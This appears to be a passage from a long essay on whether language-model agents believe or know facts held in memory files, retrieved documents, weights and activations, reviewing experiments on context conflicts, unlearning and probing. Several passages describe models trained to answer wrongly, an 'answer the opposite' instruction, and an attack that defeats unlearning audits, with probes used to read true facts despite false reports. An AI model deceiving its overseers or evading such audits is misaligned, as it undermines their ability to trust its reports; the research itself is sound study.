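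He does not think this is enough to make a notebook a kind of memory. Human memory reconstructs the past by altering and combining what it has stored, while a notebook is designed to preserve what is written in it. Loader (2013), in *Is my memory an extended notebook?*, similarly objects that the story of Otto treats Inga's memory like a notebook, and suggests that we might instead think of remembering as a type of action. Some agent scaffolds only add to the memory file, while others have the model rewrite it. A rewritten file is more like human memory but less useful for establishing what the agent had learned.

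Michaelian does not think his argument refutes the extended mind. Under the parity principle, the notebook need not do what memory does, as long as we would call its function cognitive if something in the head performed it. He thinks we clearly would.

The philosopher Robert Rupert drew a stronger conclusion in 2004. As Michaelian reports, Rupert held that external records and internal memory need different explanations, and he preferred to say that thinking depends heavily on the environment but does not include it. One difference he discussed is interference, in which similar memories disrupt each other, whereas a new address in Otto's notebook does not disrupt an old one. Clark and Chalmers regard such differences as shallow. They say that a broader notion of belief, which covers both Otto and Inga, captures what matters for explaining action.

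Which view is more useful probably depends on what one wants to explain. The broader notion is enough to explain why an agent refused to pay, but to explain why it made a mistake, a developer needs to treat the store separately. In Khan and Lipizzi's experiment, duplicate notes crowded other facts out of the fixed number of search results. When the scaffold blocked duplicates, the agents' average recall rose from 3.6–4.8 facts out of five, depending on the model, to 4.8–5. A developer who recorded only that the agent "believed" all five facts would not have found this fault. The fault also weakens the argument from simplicity, because the extra step that seems pointless in explaining Otto's walk is often the one a developer needs to inspect.

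### Being coupled to a mind and being part of one

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa made a more basic objection in 2001. They argued that no degree of speed or reliability in using a resource can show that it is part of a person's thinking, because the resource might only supply the thinking with input. The invoice agent, for example, depends on the bank's database for every payment. The database may respond in milliseconds and almost never fail, but few people would say that the agent believes everything in it.

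Clark and Chalmers have a partial answer. They say a closely coupled system can count as a cognitive system, but their case for Otto's belief depends on the role the notebook entry plays. The entry guides Otto's actions as a belief does, and they argue that being outside the skin cannot by itself disqualify it. Most of the bank's records play no such role for the agent. Khan and Lipizzi accept that no measurement of speed or reliability can show that a store is part of a mind, and they make their claim conditional on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays. Someone who rejects functionalism can accept all their measurements and still call the store a tool.

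A developer can write a rule without settling this dispute by requiring the agent to treat notes in its memory file as known, whether or not they are part of its mind. The dispute matters more when the rule is worded only as "if you know", and someone has to decide afterwards what "know" covered.

### Finding the equivalent of Otto's head

The parity principle is also harder to apply to a language-model agent than to Otto, because it compares a resource with something in the head, and it is less clear what counts as the agent's head. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares the external storage in an agent's scaffold to a notebook, and treats the context window as working memory and the weights as long-term knowledge. It also notes that studies discussing cognition differ in whether they mean the bare model, the model with its scaffold, or the model among other agents.

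*The Library Theorem* describes a model with an indexed file system as a different cognitive system from the model alone, because the two together can do what neither can do separately. This supports treating the combination as one system when measuring what it can do, but it does not show that the system believes every sentence in the files.

Clark has reached a more cautious verdict about Digital Andy, an AI system that he, Smart and Clowes built to answer questions in his manner. They divided 58 of his publications into passages and stored them in a database. When a user asks a question, an application finds the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the model's prompt. The answers therefore depend on a store outside the model. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) nevertheless conclude in *ChatGPT, extended* that Digital Andy is not an extended AI system.

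Otto decides to consult his notebook, whereas Digital Andy's application searches the database before the model has processed the question. This difference matters for the memory file because the scaffold in the invoice example works the same way as Digital Andy's application. If the agent is the model alone, it resembles a patient whose carer reads out the relevant entries at the right moments, but if the agent also includes the scaffold, it looks up the entries itself.

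Whether the agent meets the condition of constant use can therefore depend on whether we already count the scaffold as part of the agent. So the conditions alone cannot fully determine the agent's boundary. They are most useful once we have settled that the scaffold's routine operations belong to the agent and want to know which of the stores the agent can reach are also part of it.

### Sentences as beliefs and desires

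Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, are more direct about what language agents believe. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues placed in a simulated town called Smallville in 2023. Each agent has a file called a memory stream, which contains its observations, plans and backstory in English. A language model scores the memories for importance, selects relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them, and writes plans that go back into the file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say the best candidate for an agent's belief that P is a sentence in its memory stream that states P, and the best candidate for a desire that P is a sentence of the form "You desire that P".

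One agent's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the town's other residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say all these conversations would be hard to explain without mentioning the goal.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that several leading theories of belief support their claim. On one, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it were true. On another, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its behaviour well. The agents arguably fit both theories. A third theory, which they take from Jerry Fodor, requires internal states that can be true or false, that cause behaviour, and that mostly fit our everyday generalisations about belief and desire. They think the sentences in the memory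 stream meet this description too. In *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), they explain that a stored sentence is a belief and not, say, a plan because the agent's architecture gives it that role by determining how it enters the model's input.

They acknowledge exceptions. Some philosophers think belief involves a disposition to have conscious experiences. Others define it by its role in an empirical theory of human cognition, and a language agent may be too different from a person to fit. Schwitzgebel proposes the term "belief\*" for belief without any commitment to consciousness. Belief\* would be enough for most rules about agents, since a developer who forbids payments to closed accounts presumably wants the rule to apply whether or not the agent is conscious.

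The strongest reply accepts that beliefs depend on their role and questions whether the sentences play it. Suppose a scaffold reverses the meaning of every note on saving and again on retrieval. If the file says "the account is open", the agent receives "the account is closed" and refuses payment. By its role, the stored note is the belief that the account is closed, so anyone reading the file would misidentify what the agent believed. This design is unrealistic, but ordinary agents raise a milder version of the problem. The search may never select a sentence in the file, or the model may receive the sentence and act as if it were not there. In either case, the sentence has little claim to be a belief. *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing* (Bradley, 2025) argues along broadly similar lines that both the behaviour and the architecture of language agents raise doubts about whether they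 have mental states of the relevant kind.

This reply shows that finding a sentence in the file is only partial evidence that the agent believes it. A checker also needs to know whether the agent would have acted differently if the sentence had been different. Some memory records could still be beliefs.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for beliefs in a language model's internal representations and its dispositions to act, so the model may have candidate beliefs before anyone gives it a memory file. A note that an account is closed could then conflict with something the model already represents, leaving two candidates for what the agent believes about the account.

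### Belief, knowledge and credit

Even if Otto's notebook contains his beliefs, it may not contain knowledge. Twin Otto believes that the museum is on 51st Street, but he cannot know this because the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto's belief that it is on 53rd Street is true, but K φ is still false if the runs include one in which the museum is on 51st Street and he has written "53rd Street" by mistake.

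K φ can also hold without belief. For example, it holds for an agent that has never opened the supplier's folder if the folder is inside the boundary. Most philosophers think knowledge requires belief, so they would deny that this agent knows. A checker could follow them by first using Clark and Chalmers's conditions, or Michaelian's weaker ones, to decide which stores to include, and then applying the definition of K φ to those stores.

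Many epistemologists who study extended knowledge think that a true belief is knowledge only if its truth owes enough to the believer's own abilities. Suppose a nurse secretly corrects Otto's notebook every night. His beliefs about addresses would be reliably true, but the nurse would seem to deserve the credit. The original Otto has a better claim to credit because he writes the entries himself and keeps the notebook in order. One can also argue that if the notebook is part of his mind, its reliability is one of his abilities, just as the reliability of Inga's memory is one of hers. But this argument depends on the extended mind thesis, so it won't persuade someone who doubts the thesis.

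Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents can have knowledge. They point out that an artificial system can form beliefs by methods as reliable as we like. Its beliefs can be sensitive, meaning it would not hold them if they were false, and safe, meaning they could not easily have been false. Once we accept that such beliefs can be justified at all, they see little reason to deny that some are knowledge.

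Credit for an accurate note in the invoice agent's file might be shared among the accounts department that sent the notice, the developer who built the search, and the model that wrote the note. This seems not to matter for a rule against paying accounts the agent knows are closed, because the rule exists to prevent the payment, and the note is an equally good reason to stop no matter who deserves credit for it. It matters more for a rule such as "confirm new bank details only if you have verified them yourself". An agent that finds the correct details in its memory file may know they are correct and still break that rule by confirming them.

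## A retrieved document that contradicts what the model learned in training

An agent may have an answer to a question before it opens any file, because the model learned the answer in training. Suppose a purchasing agent has to post a contract to a supplier called Calder Paper. When asked where the supplier's head office is, the model answers "Leeds" from its weights alone. The agent then retrieves a trade directory page that lists the head office in Bristol. One of the agent's rules forbids it to send documents to an address it knows is out of date.

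This conflict could arise in two ways. In the "moved" run, Calder Paper moved from Leeds to Bristol after the model's training, so the directory is right. In the "misprint" run, the company is still in Leeds and the directory is wrong.

| | Moved run | Misprint run |
|---|---|---|
| Actual head office | Bristol | Leeds |
| Answer from the weights alone | Leeds | Leeds |
| City on the retrieved page | Bristol | Bristol |
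| Answer if the model follows the page | Right | Wrong |
| Answer if the model ignores the page | Wrong | Right |

The weights and the context are the same in both runs. If a checker accepts both runs, the agent doesn't know whether the office is in Bristol or Leeds, even if its boundary includes the weights and the context. At most, it knows that the office is in one of the two cities.

The checker might reasonably treat a misprint in this directory as too remote to count. If so, the agent in the moved run knows that the office is in Bristol, whether or not the model uses the page. If the model ignores the page and the agent posts the contract to Leeds, the agent breaks the rule. But if the rule requires algorithmic knowledge, the agent doesn't break it, because it would answer "Leeds" if asked where the office is.

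If the page says Bristol because of a misprint, the checker has to include the misprint run, since it is the actual one. The agent then doesn't know that the office is in Bristol, because the office is in Leeds. A model that ignores the page correctly answers "Leeds", but the agent still doesn't know that the office is there unless the checker rules out the possibility that it has moved. If the office had moved, the model would normally still answer "Leeds", because its weights and context would be the same.

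### How often models follow the document

To test how models respond to documents that contradict what they learned in training, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They recorded each model's answer without a document, then supplied a document in which they had sometimes altered the answer, for example by multiplying a dose by ten. When the model's original answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o switched to the document's answer in 61% of cases and Claude Opus in 31%. When only the document was right, both models followed it in 90% of cases. Models followed a document less often if its answer was far from their own, or if they had given their own answer a high probability.

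In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) ran a similar test on five later models, with 450 questions mostly about creative works such as films and books. Each document was one confident sentence with a substituted answer, such as the name of a different director. In some trials, the model received the sentence and the question together. In others, it answered first and then received the sentence, presented as a new source that disagreed. For 100 of the questions, he also told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the document.

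| Model | Sentence and question together | After the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

Without a document, the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, so following the sentence often meant replacing one wrong answer with another. This doesn't fully explain the high rates. When one message reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer and gave the contrary sentence, the model followed the sentence on 98% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. Models held on to well-known facts more often once they had answered. GPT-5.5 then followed the sentence for 95% of the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 71% of the most-viewed.

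Telling the model to use its own knowledge worked much less well in an experiment that gave GPT-5.2 fuller passages. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, asked each question in several ways and kept only those on which the model consistently gave one answer and rejected the alternative. When the passage agreed with that answer, GPT-5.2 chose the answer 89.2% of the time. The share fell to 33.7% with a plausible contrary passage and to 71.8% with an implausible one. The questions came from datasets in which more than one answer can be acceptable, so following a plausible passage didn't necessarily make the model wrong, but it did go against the instruction. The two experiments don't show whether the difference from GPT-5.5's result comes from the model, the passages or the explicit warning about errors.

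Even the wording of the question can affect which answer a model gives. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models prompts that, for example, stated that London is the capital of Poland and then asked for Poland's capital. Changing only the form of the question shifted the rate at which a model gave its learned answer by up to 95 percentage points in their detailed results, though their abstract gives 80. When they put an irrelevant passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question, the rate at which one Pythia model followed the statement rose from 29% to 93%. The same kind of passage had the opposite effect in some other models.

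Smaller models rarely gave a book's real author when the prompt named someone else, but they could not name the real author even without the false statement in the prompt, which suggests they had not learned the fact. So when an agent follows a document, a checker should not assume that the agent had learned a different answer.

Given these results, algorithmic knowledge depends on the exact wording of the question. With the directory page in its context, the purchasing agent might answer "Bristol" to one wording and "Leeds" to another. A checker who asks the agent what it knows should choose the wording in advance, preferably keeping it close to the situation in which the agent acted.

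### Whether the document was enough to answer the question

The directory page names a city, but a page that reported only that Calder Paper had moved would not answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient for a question if its information supports some plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for naming Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

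A context can be sufficient even when the answer it supports is wrong, as with the misprinted page, so a sufficient context may give the agent no knowledge. Sufficiency is easier to check than K φ, though, because a checker needs only the question and the text.

Joren and colleagues found that leading models from 2024 answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. Others combined the context with something the model had learned in training. In one example, the context listed the actresses in a film, and the model had to supply the role that one of them had played in a television series. Retrieval also made models decline fewer questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them.

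Suppose the retrieved page reports that Calder Paper has moved into its parent company's building, and the model learned in training that the parent company is in Bristol. Determining the city requires both the context and the weights. To credit the agent with this knowledge, the checker has to include the weights in the local state, but the definition of K φ works poorly with weights.

### Why fixed weights add nothing to K φ

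The difficulty, and the repair described below, are inferences from the definition of K φ. Write the agent's local state as a pair (w, c), where w is the weights and c is the context. If every run uses the same weights, then for any two contexts c and c′,

(w, c) = (w, c′) if and only if c = c′.

Adding the weights to the local state therefore doesn't let the agent tell any more situations apart, so it knows exactly the same facts as it would if the local state were the context alone.

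Suppose the weights are the same in every run. If the parent company is in Bristol in some runs and in Cardiff in others, the agent does not know from its weights where the parent is, even in a Bristol run where the model answers "Bristol". If the parent is in Bristol in every run, the agent does know this, but so would an agent whose weights were random numbers. The verdict therefore does not depend on what the model learned, whichever set of runs the checker picks.

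The repair is to make training part of each run. The state of the world affects the training data, and the data affect the weights:

w = T(d, s),

where d is the training data, s stands for the random choices made during training, and T is the training procedure. In the Bristol run, the data include company reports that give Bristol, and in the Cardiff run they give Cardiff. If no run with the parent outside Bristol produces the weights from the Bristol run, a model with those weights knows that the parent was in Bristol when its developer collected the data. As long as the parent has not moved since, and the retrieved page is reliable, the agent can also know where Calder Paper is. A model with random weights no longer gets this credit, because the same random numbers could occur in the Cardiff run.

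Under the repaired definition, the model could count as knowing almost every fact in its training data, because K φ counts even a difference in the weights that no prompt would reveal. A checker can avoid this by replacing the weights in the local state with the model's answers to a fixed list of questions. A difference in the weights then counts only if it changes an answer. But the checker has to choose the questions, and Fouilhé and colleagues' results suggest that the wording will matter a great deal.

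Someone also has to decide how the training data might have differed. If the possible runs include one where the parent is in Cardiff but every report mistakenly places them in Bristol, training can produce the same weights as in the run where the parent really is in Bristol. The model then no longer knows where the parent is. This is the same problem as the directory's misprint, except that the error occurs earlier, in the training data.

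The largest practical difficulty is that the comparison requires models that nobody has trained. Machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model, has a similar problem. Its formal definitions compare the result with a model trained without those data. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that an outside verifier generally has no such model. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports an audit designed to work without one. The audit could certify a model in only a third of cases, and an attack that suppressed answers defeated its tests in a quarter of cases. Checking K φ would be harder, because it requires knowing what the model would be like if the fact were different. Deleting the reports about Bristol is not enough, because other reports would have been written if the parent were in Cardiff.

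### Removing a fact from the weights and supplying it in the context

Unlearning can also create the reverse of the directory case, where the context provides an answer that the weights no longer do. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that even perfect unlearning cannot stop a model from using information that someone supplies later. They count any information available to the model as knowledge, whether it is in the weights, in the context or in a source the model can retrieve.

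Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a developer who removes the concept of a tiger from a model. The model keeps the concepts of cat, big and striped, some of which it needs for other animals, such as zebras. A user can then describe a tiger as a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. A model that had never trained on anything about tigers would have the same weakness, so a better unlearning method would not help. They offer this as an argument and report no experiments.

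In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an unlearned model can look things up. They scored a small Qwen model on facts about public figures by measuring how much of the reference answer appeared in its reply.

| Version of the model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.7 | 74.6 |
| After unlearning | 44.6 | 68.6 |
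| After unlearning and further training | Not reported | 47.5 |

With tools, the unlearned model scored higher than the original model did without them. The further training penalised the model for trying to find the facts as well as revealing them, but it did not remove them from the sources the tools could reach. If those sources are inside the boundary, the agent's knowledge in the sense of K φ may be unchanged, although it produces the facts less often.

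*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) found that leading methods for making a model unlearn information often prevent it from using that information even when the prompt contains the correct answer. This can produce the same mismatch between context and reply as when a model ignores the directory page. The paper also introduced versions of these methods that largely preserve the model's ability to use the information when it appears in the prompt.

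These findings limit what anyone can conclude from a certificate that a model does not know something. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a system that checks a specific model before release, in some cases by comparing it with retraining on the data the developer has kept. Suppose a model passes a perfect version of this test, so that its weights could equally well have come from training without a particular report. Nobody could then tell from the weights whether the report was in the training data, but the weights may still contain the fact it reported, because other documents may imply it. The test also does not cover anything a scaffold later adds to the context.

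Widening the boundary can add knowledge, so the whole agent may still know a fact that its weights lack. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, therefore define unlearning for an agent relative to a declared boundary on the information it can access. Their test uses whichever permitted strategy for prompting the agent and using its memory and tools recovers the most target information on average. The agent passes if this strategy recovers no more than a set amount and the agent keeps most of its other abilities. A certificate of unlearning therefore has to name the stores and tools it covers, and it would need renewing when someone connects a new one. Testers cannot try every permitted strategy, so the certificate would also depend on how thoroughly they searched.

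### Whether a tool makes a claim better supported

The purchasing agent might try to resolve the conflict about Calder Paper by consulting another tool. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that passing a claim through a tool does not by itself make the claim better supported. They define a claim's warrant as the observations that support it and the accepted rules of inference that connect them to it. A step improves the warrant only if it adds an observation or a rule that someone has validated independently. "Semantic laundering" occurs when a system treats a weakly supported claim as strongly supported after passing it through a tool that added neither.

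They sort tools into observers (such as sensors and database queries), computations (such as sorting and filtering), and generators (such as language models). They think an agent can treat the results of observers and computations as observations, but not the output of generators.

A calculator is a useful test of this argument. Suppose the agent is buying 28 pallets of paper at £347 each. The model estimates the total at £9,616, and the calculator returns £9,716. The calculator adds no observation, but it applies a validated rule, so its result is better supported than the estimate. This improves only the multiplication. If the model guessed the number of pallets, the total is no better supported than that guess. This agrees with Romanchuk and Bondar's definitions, although their sample code is stricter and would label the calculator's result as weak.

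The equation 28 × 347 = 9,716 is true in every run, so under the definition of K φ the agent knew it before using the calculator. K φ therefore cannot capture what the calculator contributes. Algorithmic knowledge can, because the agent could produce the correct answer only after it had the calculator.

Now suppose the tool is a second language model labelled "address expert", and it answers "Leeds". Romanchuk and Bondar say this answer is not an observation, however capable the second model is. They offer a theorem to argue that some circular justification is inevitable in a scaffold that treats outputs from agents and tools as the same type of claim, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets model outputs influence which claims it accepts.

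This is convincing if both models learned from the same old data. They would both answer "Leeds" whether or not Calder Paper had moved, so their agreement would not help the agent distinguish the moved run from the misprint run. It is less convincing if the expert learned from newer data or has access to the company register. Its answer might then differ between the two runs, and adding it to the context could give the agent knowledge it lacked. The proof assumes that the expert's answer comes from the same kind of process as the agent's claim, but two processes of the same kind can have different information.

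Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that a language model may lose the connection between a claim and the evidence for it, so a scaffold should not treat the model's output as an observation without an explicit guarantee. This is a sensible default, but good enough evidence of the expert's reliability might provide that guarantee.

There is some evidence that what models learned in training affects how they check answers. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grading with human grading on 50 examples. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with the human graders averaged 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans. In one example, the task was to answer from a passage that recommended absurd treatments for toothache. GPT-4o marked a faithful answer as incorrect because the advice was harmful. An address expert might similarly reject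 a correct directory page because it conflicts with an address learned in training.

Observer tools need some caution too, because a query to the trade directory returns whatever someone entered there, although Romanchuk and Bondar describe a database query as returning the actual state of the world. The result is strong evidence that the directory lists Bristol, but its strength as evidence that the head office is in Bristol depends on how the publisher collects and checks entries. Querying the same directory again won't settle that.

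## Facts in the prompt, and whether they can be read from the activations

An agent can fail to act on a fact that its prompt states plainly. Suppose a human-resources agent has a rule not to send a British tax form to any employee it knows lives abroad. Its prompt contains a long staff file with the sentence "Greg lives in Italy", and the agent sends Greg the form. If the file is reliable and the local state is the context, the agent knew where Greg lived and broke the rule. Someone defending the agent might reply that nothing in the model's computation represented where Greg lived.

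To assess this defence, a checker has to look at the activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for each token at each of a series of layers. The sentence about Greg can affect these numbers at every later token, but that doesn't show that the model has represented the fact in a form it can use. Three tests ask for more:

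- Decoding: a probe can recover from the activations that Greg lives in Italy.
- Use: if a researcher changes the part of the activations that carries the fact, the model's behaviour changes to match.
- Report: the model answers "Italy" when someone asks where Greg lives.

### Why the decoder needs limits

Without limits on the probe, almost anything passes the decoding test. Let x be the text and a(x) all the activations that the model computes from it. Since the earliest activations encode the text word by word, a decoder can recover x from a(x). Now let f(x) be any fact that the text determines. There is always a decoder D for which

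D(a(x)) = f(x),

because D can first recover the text and then work out f for itself. For example, if a prompt contains the product of two large prime numbers, a powerful enough decoder could read the product from the activations and factorise it, even if the model could not. To say that information is "in the activations" in this sense is only to say that it follows from the context.

Researchers therefore usually restrict the probe to a linear classifier, which compares weighted sums of the activations and can do little reasoning of its own. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) describes problems with linear probes too. On some tasks, probes have learned to predict random labels with comparably high accuracy, so a good score may show only that the probe has learned the task. There is also evidence that models encode some complex concepts in a non-linear form, which a linear probe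 would miss.

Jin and Rinard suggest keeping the same model and changing what the probe has to find. Their model had trained on short programs that move a robot around a grid. The training text gave the grid before and after each program, and the probe had to recover the grids in between. They then compare this with a probe for the grids that would result if the commands had different meanings. Provided that the altered task is a fair comparison, which roughly means that it is no harder to learn, the model itself deserves some of the credit if

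accuracy with the real meanings − accuracy with the altered meanings > 0.

They report evidence that the model had learned to represent the intermediate grids, but acknowledge that the method requires knowing what the text would have been under other meanings, which is difficult outside artificial settings. A checker with a staff file could use a cruder control, such as training the same kind of probe on labels that assign each employee a random country.

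### Reading the contents of a beaker

An early study, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), found that a linear probe could recover facts that a text implies but never states. It tested two models, BART and T5, on texts that listed the contents of several beakers and then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. Other texts came from a game in which a player explores rooms and handles objects. The probe had to recover the situation at the end, for example that a beaker was now empty. The table gives the percentage of items (beakers, or objects and pairs of objects) and of complete situations for which the probe got every fact right.

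| Method | Beakers: items | Beakers: situations | Game: items | Game: situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on an untrained model | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assume nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

The untrained model is a useful control because its activations also depend on the text. T5 did only about 11 percentage points better than this control on individual beakers. Its advantage was much clearer on the complete state of the beakers, but the probe recovered that state in only one text in seven.

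Li and colleagues also tested whether T5 uses this information when it generates text. They wrote two texts with the same starting contents, one ending with an instruction to empty the first beaker and the other with an instruction to empty the second. In the activations from the first text, they replaced those for the second beaker's description with the corresponding ones from the second text. The combination should represent both beakers as empty, though no actual text had produced it. With the combined activations, 75.4% of T5's next instructions made sense if both beakers were empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the original texts.

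This shows that the decoded states influence what the model writes but, as Li and colleagues note, not whether errors in those states cause the model's mistakes. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reports that a test of models' predictions gave different results from probes of this kind, and suggests that the models either were not capturing the state of the world or were not using it.

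The position of the probe also matters. Li and colleagues read a beaker's final state from the activations for the words that first described it. This can work because the parts of BART and T5 that they probed process text in both directions, so later instructions affect the activations for earlier words. Most current chat models process text only from left to right. If the staff file later adds that Greg has moved to Leeds, the activations for "Greg lives in Italy" cannot reflect the move, and a probe applied there would still return Italy.

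### Joining a name to a country

Suppose the file contains "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru." A probe that finds only the two names and two countries doesn't show who lives where. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built probes that return complete statements, such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). They studied Tulu-2-13b, an instruction-following version of Llama 2. Each text gave the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, six facts in all.

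The country probe uses one direction u per country, which is the average of the activations associated with that country at a middle layer minus the average for all countries. At each token, with activations Z, the probe computes u · Z for every country and returns the country with the highest value, or "none" if no value passes a threshold. Similar probes find names, occupations and foods.

The next step uses an earlier discovery by Feng and Steinhardt. They had found that the activations for a name or country can be split into a part for the word itself and a part that acts like a tag:

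Z(Greg) = word(Greg) + name tag 0
Z(Italy) = word(Italy) + country tag 0
Z(Laura) = word(Laura) + name tag 1
Z(Peru) = word(Peru) + country tag 1

Tags with the same number tie a name to a country. To find which directions in the activations carry the tags, Feng and colleagues first moved the two name tags to their midpoint and did the same with the country tags, so that the model's answers about who lived where were no better than chance. They then considered pairs of small changes, one to the names in one direction and one to the countries in another, and measured how much each pair raised the probability of the right answers. The pairs that restored the link showed which directions carry the tags. Fifty dimensions out of 5,120 were enough to capture the tags, and Feng and colleagues call these dimensions the binding subspace.

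Finally, the probe matches each country with the closest name in this subspace. "Italy" is closer to "Greg" than to "Laura", so the probe returns LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

A test of whether the model uses this information also supports the binding step. Feng and colleagues took texts about three people and swapped the 50-dimensional parts of two names' activations, leaving the rest unchanged. When asked where each person lived, the model exchanged the two people's countries. Swapping randomly chosen dimensions did not change which person was tied to which country without also changing the words themselves.

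The probes work in a very limited domain, though. Each category has between 14 and 60 possible values, and the probe treats any country tied to a name as the place where that person lives, so it would presumably return LivesIn(Greg, Italy) even for "Greg used to live in Italy". When the text named three people, the closeness measure did not clearly separate the second from the third, and a staff file may name hundreds.

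### When the model's answers contradict the prompt

Feng and colleagues trained their probes on simple English sentences, then tested them on short stories and their Spanish translations. They compared the probes' results with the model's answers to questions about each person. They also created conditions in which the model would answer wrongly. In one, they put "Always answer the opposite" before the text. In another, they trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts, as an attacker might.

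In the table, "all six" is the percentage of texts for which a method recovered exactly the right facts. "Overlap" is the number of facts that appear in both the method's list and the true list, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Text and condition | Asking: all six | Asking: overlap | Probe: all six | Probe: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 100 | 1.00 | 97 | 0.99 |
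| Stories | 93 | 0.98 | 55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 40 | 0.78 | 26 | 0.78 |
| Simple sentences, "opposite" | 7 | 0.49 | 98 | 0.99 |
| Stories, "opposite" | 4 | 0.48 | 55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish, "opposite" | 6 | 0.51 | 24 | 0.76 |
| Spanish, trained to answer wrongly | 0 | 0.00 | 9 | 0.68 |

Telling the model to answer the opposite ruined its answers but barely changed the probe's results. So a fact can pass the decoding test even when the model's report is wrong. This is not very surprising, because a model probably has to represent the right answer to deliberately avoid it. The results were less clear for the model trained to answer wrongly. The probe still recovered many of the facts, but it got all six right in only 9% of texts.

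Asking the model was still more accurate than probing its activations on the ordinary stories, where the probe made at least one mistake in 45% of texts. A checker with no reason to distrust the model's answers might therefore do better to ask it.

The activations can also misrepresent the prompt. In a further experiment, each text stated the gender and occupation of two people, sometimes against stereotype. Both the model's answers and the binding measure were less accurate for the texts that went against stereotype, although the binding measure was much less biased. Feng and colleagues conclude that some of the bias affects how the model ties facts together in the first place. This matters for a rule about what the agent knows, because the model can represent something different from what the text states.

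### How a truth direction responds to other sentences

Other researchers look for a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones on any subject. A checker could then use one probe for "Greg lives in Italy" and every other sentence in the file. But a sentence's position along such a direction depends on the text before it.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured this with pairs of statements, such as the premise "Four children are playing in some water", which supports "The children are wet". They also marked some premises as incorrect, replaced others with unrelated sentences or random characters, and removed others. For Llama 2 7B, the table gives the average probability of truth that one type of linear probe assigned to answers to school science questions. They trained one probe of this type on answers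 without premises and another on answers that followed relevant premises.

| What comes before the answer | Probe trained without premises | Probe trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Premises that support it | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| The same premises, marked incorrect | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Premises that contradict it | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| The same premises, marked incorrect | 0.41 | 0.40 |

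These averages move in sensible directions, but irrelevant text also changes the probes' output, which is more worrying. Ignoring the direction of the change, unrelated sentences changed the probability from the probe trained without premises about 0.9 times as much as relevant sentences did, and random characters changed it slightly more than relevant sentences did. For the probe trained with premises, both ratios fell to between 0.5 and 0.6. An unrelated page in the staff file could therefore change a probe's result about Greg. Before relying on such a probe, a checker should measure how much its output changes when filler replaces the surrounding pages.

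Schouten and colleagues then moved the activations for a premise along the truth direction, away from true, and measured the effect with the same direction. The probability of answers that followed from the premise fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of contradicted answers rose. This suggests that the model uses the direction when it relates one sentence to another. This measurement does not show whether what the model would say or do also changed.

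They also found signs that training a model to follow instructions makes it more likely to treat earlier statements as true, even against its own assessment. This is relevant when a document in the prompt contradicts what the model's weights encode. They repeat other researchers' warning that a supposed truth direction may track something else, such as whether people commonly believe a sentence.

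### Information and use

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why a good probe is not enough to show that a system represents something. Philosophers have often appealed to two kinds of principle to explain what mental states represent. On the first, a state represents something if it carries information about it, meaning that the two vary together. On the second, what a state represents depends on how the system uses it in later processing and behaviour. Probing tests only for information, and correlations are easy to find.

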